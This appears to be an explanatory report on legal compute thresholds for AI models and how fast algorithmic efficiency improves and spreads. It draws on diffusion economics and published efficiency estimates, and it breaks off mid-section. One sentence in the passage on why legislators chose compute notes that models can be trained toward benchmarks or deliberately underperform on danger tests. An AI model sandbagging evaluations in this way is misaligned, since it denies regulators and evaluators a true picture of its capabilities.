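# How quickly algorithmic efficiency advances spread between AI developers, and what that means for compute thresholds

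## What are algorithmic efficiency and compute thresholds?

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability an AI training method yields for a given amount of computation. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or policy treats a model, or the company behind it, differently. As of December 2026, the European Union and three US states have enacted laws with such thresholds, all of which use computation as a proxy for what a model can do. The proxy becomes less accurate over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and these methods spread to other developers. How fast they spread determines how many developers can reach a given level of capability while staying below a threshold.

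### Training runs and how to count them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model processes a huge amount of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Later stages include fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters based on how the attempts score. A training run is one execution of such a process from start to finish.

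A training run consists of a very long series of additions and multiplications. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them is the model's training compute. Chip makers quote a different unit, FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

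Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is a rough estimate. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would come to 1.2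 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than the model six times its size, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The Commission does this for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak, the model took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and nearly eight months to perform 10^26.

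What counts toward the total matters about as much as the formula. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider includes the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even samples it discarded. It may leave out exploratory research that yields only lessons for the researchers, so even a large amount of computation used to find a more efficient training method need not count toward the model that benefits. It may also leave out the computation that trained a "parent" model used in distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so the distilled model does not inherit a stronger parent's total. The guidelines also allow a 30 percent error margin, so a good-faith estimate could put a model close to the threshold on either side of it.

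### Money, hardware and algorithms

A developer who wants a more capable model can spend more, using more chips for longer. For years this was the most visible source of progress. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. That growth outpaced the fall in the price of computation, so training costs rose steeply. Better hardware also helps, since each new generation of chips performs more operations per dollar. The third route is better algorithms, which here covers model architectures, training procedures and more efficient use of data.

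A model's training FLOP count reflects spending and hardware improvements but not better algorithms. If a developer doubles its budget, or buys chips that are twice as cost-effective, it can double its training compute, and a regulator who checks the total will see the change. If it finds a training method that is twice as efficient, the model improves but the total stays the same. Cheaper hardware therefore brings more developers above a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability below it.

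Some gains come from outside the main training run. The same article reports that many methods applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some matched an increase of more than twentyfold, at a small fraction of the cost. A developer can also let a finished model use more computation on each answer, which makes the system more capable without adding to the count of training operations.

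### The efficiency multiplier and effective compute

The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a developer using 2024 methods needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model that scores 70 percent on some test, and a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The multiplier is 10^25 divided by 2.5 × 10^24, which is 4.

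Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier relative to a baseline year. If the developer in the example uses the new method with the full 10^25 FLOP, it has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute at 2024 levels, and its model should be about as good as one trained with four times as many operations under the old method. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens this to adjusting prices for inflation. A FLOP today contributes more to a model's performance than one did in the baseline year, so compute figures from different years have to be converted for a fair comparison.

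Separate improvements compound. Two methods that each halve the compute requirement give a combined multiplier of 4 if they do not overlap. They may often overlap, for instance if both remove the same useless data.

The inflation analogy makes effective compute sound slightly better defined than it is. Statistical agencies have settled procedures for building a price index, but according to the article, there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. A multiplier is always specific to a particular test, and a method that cuts the compute needed for a mathematics benchmark by a factor of four may save much less on a test of general knowledge. The multiplier can also depend on the size of the training run used to measure it. Any single figure for the rate of progress, such as the article's older estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, therefore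 depends on the choice of calculation method, test and training run size.

### Why legislators chose training compute

A legislator worried about dangerous models would ideally test them for danger, but the results arrive only after the developer has paid for the training run. Evaluators using different methods can also reach different answers about the same model, and developers can train toward a known benchmark or deliberately underperform on it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one.

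Training compute avoids most of this. A developer has to reserve chips well in advance, so it knows the approximate total before training starts. The EU AI Act relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. The total also has a fairly clear meaning, and outsiders can, at least in principle, reconstruct it afterwards from cloud companies' records, because those companies bill by the chip-hour. A compute threshold also spares small developers without having to define "small". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and few universities or startups can spend that much on one model.

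The last requirement is that compute should track capability, which it does only loosely. Researchers have found smooth mathematical relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's average prediction error. Practical abilities are harder to predict from compute. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Specialized models don't follow the pattern. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a frontier language model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concludes that a threshold should act as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

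Some of these reasons become less convincing as algorithms improve. Better algorithms don't make FLOP harder to estimate or verify, but they weaken the link between a given number of FLOP and a given level of capability. This also undermines the assumption that only rich companies can build the models a legislator has in mind.

### The thresholds as of December 2026

The first threshold of this kind to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had passed it when the order was issued. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 and Google's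 Gemini Ultra had already passed.

Three states have written the American figure into law since the order ended. California adopted it first in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois was third, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard,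 since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states anyway.

The guidelines and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describe two EU thresholds. The lower one, 10^23, is only the Commission's indication of when something counts as a general-purpose AI model. The upper one, 10^25, is in the AI Act itself and concerns models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models.

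| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content; partial exemption for open-source models | Applies since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission |
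| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption the provider can contest) | The duties above, plus notification within two weeks, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; no open-source exemption | Same dates | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | All such developers: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Revenue above $500 million: also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
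| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | All such developers: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework, risk summaries, and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | All such developers: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Revenue above $500 million: also a disclosure statement, a safety framework and a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

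The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies, so a young company could train a model far above 10^26 and still owe only the lighter duties. Of the three states, only California has a law already in force. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) puts its maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is less than one percent of what GPT-4 cost to develop.

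The AI Act and the state laws use their compute thresholds differently. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most advanced, but its provider can argue that it is not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The three states define a "frontier model" by the number itself, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, whatever it can do, and no agency has an explicit power to designate it as one. An efficiency gain that takes a model below the threshold therefore matters more under the state laws than under the AI Act.

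In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company could use almost 10^25 FLOP to train it further without taking on those duties.

### A fixed number and a moving capability

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, favors mandated transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But the test for who owes that transparency is itself a rigid prescriptive rule, because the law fixes the amount of compute while the capability developers can get from it rises as methods improve and spread. At an efficiency multiplier of 10, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25, a tenth of the state threshold.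 At first only the developer that found the better methods can train the model with that little compute. Once the methods have spread, so can everyone else with the chips for a run of that size, including developers that legislators never expected to matter. The thresholds stay the same until someone acts to change them, though the Commission can adjust the EU threshold and the California Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year.

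It is less clear whether a compute threshold should track the frontier or a fixed level of risk. The Commission reads the AI Act as concerned with models that match the most advanced ones of the day, a standard that rises with the frontier. California's legislature likewise wanted to watch the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. Yet SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model remains just as able to help build a weapon after a better model comes out. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty, since its findings concede that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. A fixed threshold can thus catch models that are no longer near the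 frontier while missing newer ones that are just as dangerous as those it was written for.

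## What does the economics of technology diffusion predict?

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how inventions spread, a process called diffusion, mostly in farming and manufacturing. They have measured how long it takes, what speeds it up and what rivals pay to copy one another. Little of this work concerned software, let alone AI, but it offers equations and rough numbers for the delay that matters to compute thresholds. That delay is the technique lag, the time between one developer's first use of a training method and another's.

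### The S-shaped adoption curve

The first economist to study diffusion with data chose corn. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. In Iowa it went from 6 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948 to reach 10 percent. To compare places, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same curve, the logistic, to records from 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

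P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of acreage under hybrids at time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. Adoption therefore starts slowly, runs fastest at half the ceiling and slows down again, which gives the curve its S shape. With time in years, the share takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5.

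*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) describes the adoption of hybrid corn in each place by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, and ties all three to profit. Seed companies went first to areas that grew a lot of corn. Farmers switched fastest where yields were already high, because a 15 percent gain there meant more extra bushels. The ceiling was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent on its dry western fringe, where hybrids often weren't profitable.

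Some of the delay arose because farmers had to wait for breeders to develop separate hybrids for each growing region. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after those for the Corn Belt. A training method may similarly need reworking before it suits another developer's architecture and data. Griliches also pointed out that people notice large differences sooner than small ones. By that logic, a method that halves the compute requirement should spread faster than one that saves 5 percent, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

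Sociologists objected that education and social ties mattered as well as profit. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), a survey of the field, concludes that both sides were probably right, though economic factors alone explained the differences between states fairly well.

Industrial firms were slower than Iowa's farmers to adopt innovations. In 1961 Mansfield examined how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using one, with wide variation. Railroads were especially slow. Mansfield's *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (1965) reports that it took about fifteen years for all the major railroads to start using diesel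 locomotives and thirty for car retarders, which brake freight cars in a sorting yard.

In Mansfield's model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do and as the innovation becomes more profitable, and less likely as the required investment grows. Profitability and investment cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in how quickly innovations spread. That figure is probably weak evidence for the model, because the 1965 version of the equation has six coefficients for a dozen innovations and would fit well almost regardless of whether the model was right.

 

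Firms also differed in less predictable ways. The early adopters of one innovation were quite often late to adopt another.

Hall describes two standard explanations for the S shape. In the first, adopters differ, so as the cost of an innovation falls, it becomes worthwhile for a few firms, then for most, then for the rest. In the second, adopters learn from each other, so news of the innovation spreads like an infection. The two explanations produce similar curves, but secrecy affects them differently. A leader can use secrecy to delay followers who haven't heard of a method, but not those who already know about it and are waiting until they have enough chips to make it worthwhile.

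The logistic curve is also only a convenient approximation. Metcalfe notes that adoption is often fastest before the halfway point, and that the innovation usually improves as it spreads. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki warn in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that assuming a logistic curve can badly bias estimates of diffusion speed.

### The Bass model

A logistic curve has no account of how adoption begins, since growth is zero when nobody has adopted. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, supplied one and tested it on sales of eleven household products. The model is a single equation:

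dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the rate at which that fraction grows. The term 1 − F is the fraction still to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which a holdout adopts regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. Once half have adopted, for example, each holdout adopts at a rate of p + q/2 per year. When p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

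The time to half adoption follows in a few steps. Start with F = 0 at t = 0 and put everything involving F on one side:

dF / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = dt

The left side splits into two simpler fractions:

[1/(p + q)] × [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = dt

Integrating both sides gives the time at which adoption reaches any fraction F:

t = [1/(p + q)] × ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))]

At F = 1/2, the expression inside the logarithm becomes (p + q/2)/(p/2), or 2 + q/p. The time to half adoption is therefore:

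t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 2 per year for some AI training method. Half the developers then have it after ln(6)/2.5 = 0.72 years, or about 8.6 months. These values are illustrative assumptions, and they are far higher than researchers' estimates for ordinary products. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives estimates for a room temperature control unit, and the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* list averages for developed countries. The formula gives the following times for these published values.

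| Case | p | q | Time to half adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed AI training method | 0.5 | 2 | 8.6 months |
| Same method, with p cut tenfold | 0.05 | 2 | 22 months |
| Room temperature control unit (Lilien and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.41 | 3.5 years |
| Average for developed countries (*Product Adoption and Diffusion*) | 0.001 | 0.51 | 12 years |

The second row crudely models secrecy. If leaders stopped publishing and p fell to a tenth of its former value, half adoption would take about two and a half times as long, not ten times, because other developers would still imitate the first few to adopt the method. Secrecy that also reduced q would delay adoption further.

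Lilien and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The basic model assumes that everyone can contact everyone else and that q never changes. Forecasters can estimate its coefficients well only after several periods of sales, when the forecast is less useful. The historical data also come from products that succeeded, which makes any new product look promising. Data on AI training methods are prone to the same bias, since the methods whose spread is easiest to trace are the ones that worked.

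### How soon rivals find out, and what copying costs

The Bass model treats learning about an innovation and putting it to use as one event, but Mansfield studied them separately. In 1985 he used data from 100 American firms to measure how fast information leaks. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew the workings of a new product or process in detail within about a year.

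A competitor that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make its own version. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured both in 1981, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Imitating a product cost about 65 percent of what the original had cost to develop and introduce, and took about 70 percent of the time, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Competitors had copied 34 of the products, and the figures for the other 14 are the innovating firm's own estimates.

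Imitation costs varied widely between products. For about half of them, the imitator spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because of know-how, the practical knowledge a firm gains from long experience with related products. Patents do not reveal this knowledge, and outsiders cannot easily get it.

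Patents protected products less than one might expect. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent overall, about 30 percent for prescription drugs, and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

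Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the technique lag. Suppose a developer spends a year on a new training method, rivals learn the details a year after it works, and copying takes 70 percent as long as the original work. The lag is then 12 months plus about 8, or 20 months. This is a guess based on industrial averages that are four decades old, but it shows why a leader's advantage can outlast a leak, since rivals still need time to copy the method.

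### Spillovers and the ability to use them

When other firms benefit from research without paying for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. One way to look for spillovers is to compare an innovation's return to the firm that developed it with its return to society. Mansfield and colleagues did this for 17 industrial innovations and found a median annual return of 25 percent to the firm and 56 percent to society. The gap includes customers' savings as well as competitors' gains, so it overstates how much competitors benefit.

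Patent citations give a more direct view because they record which earlier inventions an inventor may have learned from. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson compared patents that cited an earlier invention with patents from the same field and period that did not. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same metropolitan area as the earlier invention. This suggests that knowledge travels partly through local contact, so developers in the same city should learn from each other sooner than developers far apart.

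Citations can also indicate how fast ideas spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common citation lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. These lags include the time the citing firm needed to do and write up its own work, so the idea must have reached it earlier. The difference between the two lags is more informative, and it suggests that ideas move faster in fields where companies publish.

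A competitor's research can also hurt a firm by taking away its customers, which economists call business stealing. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated this effect from knowledge spillovers by measuring how similar American firms were in the technologies they patented and the markets they sold in. Another firm's research should mostly help when the two firms share technology but not customers, and mostly hurt when the reverse is true. Spillovers were the larger effect, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research. Leading AI developers are similar in both technology and markets, so they have a lot to learn from one another and a strong reason to keep their own research secret.

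Some firms benefit more from spillovers than others. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and therefore on its own past research. A firm that does no research may be unable to tell whether a competitor's published result is important, or to reproduce it. The ability also accumulates, so a firm that stops investing in it may find it hard to catch up later.

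Consistent with this, Mansfield found that firms that spend heavily on research tend to be quick to adopt technology that others developed, and that countries that spend heavily in an industry tend to be quick to produce its new products. Big spenders differ from other firms in many ways, so the pattern does not prove that research causes faster adoption. But it is a reason to doubt that a published method is equally available to everyone who can download the paper.

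### Applying this to AI training methods

On this evidence, training methods should spread first among developers that already have research staff and chips, and later to everyone else. Methods that offer large savings and need little new equipment should spread fastest. Competitors should learn the details of a method within a year or so, even when the inventor tries to hide them, but should need more time to turn them into a working training run. Followers would keep narrowing the gap on any particular method but stay behind overall, as long as leaders kept inventing new ones.

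The analogy is weakest in the number of adopters. Each point on Griliches's curves represents thousands of farms, whereas only a handful of companies train models at the frontier. With ten developers, every adoption moves F by ten percentage points, and one company's hiring decision could change the curve. Time to half adoption may also be the wrong measure, because a regulator worried about a dangerous capability may care more about when the first follower gets it than about when half the developers have it. If one of the ten has a method and the others adopt at the rates assumed earlier, each of the nine adopts at a rate of 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 per year, or 6.3 per year between them, so the average wait for the first follower is about two months.

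Developers rarely patent training methods, so patents do little to delay imitators or disclose how the methods work. The lack of legal protection probably matters less than the lack of a public record, because patents slowed imitators in electronics only a little. Researchers cannot use patent citations to trace how training methods spread, and have to rely on papers, released code and what developers choose to reveal.

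Copying an algorithm can also be far cheaper than copying the products in Mansfield's sample, where imitation costs included pilot plants, factories and manufacturing start-up. A developer that already owns the chips can download published code and try it the same day. The 65 percent figure is therefore probably much too high for an openly released method, but it may be about right, or too low, for a secret method that depends on know-how.

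The difficulty of testing, however, can slow adoption. A farmer could plant hybrid seed in one field and learn within a season how it would do in the rest. A developer can test a training method cheaply in a small run, but the result may mislead if the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it is small in small runs and grows with training compute. Checking it at full scale would tie up thousands of chips for months. Hall points out that waiting has value when adoption involves costs a firm cannot recover and the benefit is uncertain. Followers may therefore hold off on an expensive method they already understand until a leader's model shows that it works.

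## How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

A follower whose training methods are a year out of date needs more compute than the leader to reach the same capability. How much more depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A tenfold reduction would take about two years at the lowest rate and less than seven months at the highest. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers use the same term for different measurements.

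### The historical baseline

Nobody can read algorithmic efficiency off a list of models, because each new model differs from its predecessors in size and data as well as in method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated these statistically. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the score on one of a few standard collections of text. The score was the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They then fitted a scaling law with a term for time:

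L = A / P_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that the data determine. P_eff and D_eff are the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens. Each is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows with the publication date t, in years:

P_eff = P × e^(g_P × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

If g_P and g_D were zero, a 2023 model would do no better than a 2012 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training compute is about 6 × P × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln(2) / (g_P + g_D) years. The fitted sum was about 0.99 per year, which gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is equivalent to efficiency improving about 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the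 same range, 2× to 6×.

The central figure is fairly robust. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The equation's assumptions are more of a problem. Its time term treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, which Anson Ho, a lead author of the paper, has since called clearly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he relays an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The equation also does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and it covers only pre-training.

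Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient. But Ho and colleagues (2024) did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They warned that some methods might help only at large scale, and that their results were not strong evidence that a tiny model using every modern method could match a huge older one.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

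Predicting the next word is a long way from what people use language models for. Benchmarks of practical skills are closer, but models tend to reach the top scores within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. Their data comprise 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assign each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and choose the values that best reproduce the scores in this equation:

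score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model's benchmark score again follows a logistic curve, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

A further equation relates capability to training compute C:

c = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much a model's capability rises with the log of its compute, ln(C), and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed groups of models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama qualified, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Using this value, the researchers calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. A rise of 0.297 in b increases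 capability as much as a rise of 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 in ln(C), so the yearly efficiency multiplier is e^1.77, or about 6.

This whole estimate depends on k, which is calculated from twelve models. The first two generations of Llama imply rates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and the researchers don't know why. Including the statistical error within each family, the results range from 1× to 50×. The rate also depends on which models are chosen. For those with the highest b at each date, regardless of capability, the central estimate is 9×.

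Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review is about 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, though he says his estimate might change from day to day. At 10× a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ about a million-fold in efficiency, which is hard to explain when their architectures are recognizably similar. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the difference, since developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. A more concrete comparison suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

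### Catching up to a known capability

The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Instead of using the scaling law, Scher estimated how quickly the least training compute used to reach a given score has fallen. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

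The median slope was 16× a year, and the average, using Scher's subjective weights, was 57×, which the article rounds to 60×. Slopes for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. The largest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with an enormous training run. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but researchers did not make training ten times more efficient in that week. When Scher excluded Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

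Comparing a single pair of models gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40× a year.

Rates like these measure catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. The rate of progress at the frontier is how much further a developer can get with a given budget by using better methods. Measuring that properly would mean running old methods with today's compute to see how well they do. Developers rarely have a reason to pay for that, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

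There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster. A follower can use the leader's model to train its own, through distillation or by having it generate training data. DistilBERT, an early example that the Epoch AI review describes, kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, much as the European Commission's guidelines exclude a parent model's compute from the total. Distillation helps less at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from. A follower also knows that the capability is attainable, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. And the first model to reach a level of capability is often inefficient, because its developer cared more about reaching that level than about the cost.

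Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, criticized the estimate in the comments below it. He thought the huge spread between levels showed that the method was unreliable. He also pointed out that later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen the answers, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more compute when answering. These factors all inflate the rate. But Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, and he and Scher disagreed less than their argument suggests. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, while Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

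### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

If training became 22,000 times more efficient in about a decade, we should be able to identify the inventions responsible and measure how much each contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tried to do this. The numbers below are from the revised version of November 2026.

The researchers started with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a small transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components for older ones. The components they replaced included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the normalization that keeps the model's internal numbers in a manageable range, and the way the model represents word order. They then measured how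 much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM architecture with the transformer, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76×, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

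They explain that small experiments miss most of the gain. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back directly at every earlier token in its input. The researchers trained both kinds in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a high loss, which small runs can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. A 2017-style transformer improved with scale almost as quickly as a modern one, so the later refinements the researchers tested cut the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any size.

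### A worked example of a scale-dependent gain

The fitted curves show how this works. No model can predict text perfectly, so Gundlach and colleagues subtract an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and describe the remainder, the excess loss, as a power of training compute C:

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

2017-style transformer: excess loss = 74.9 × C^−0.089

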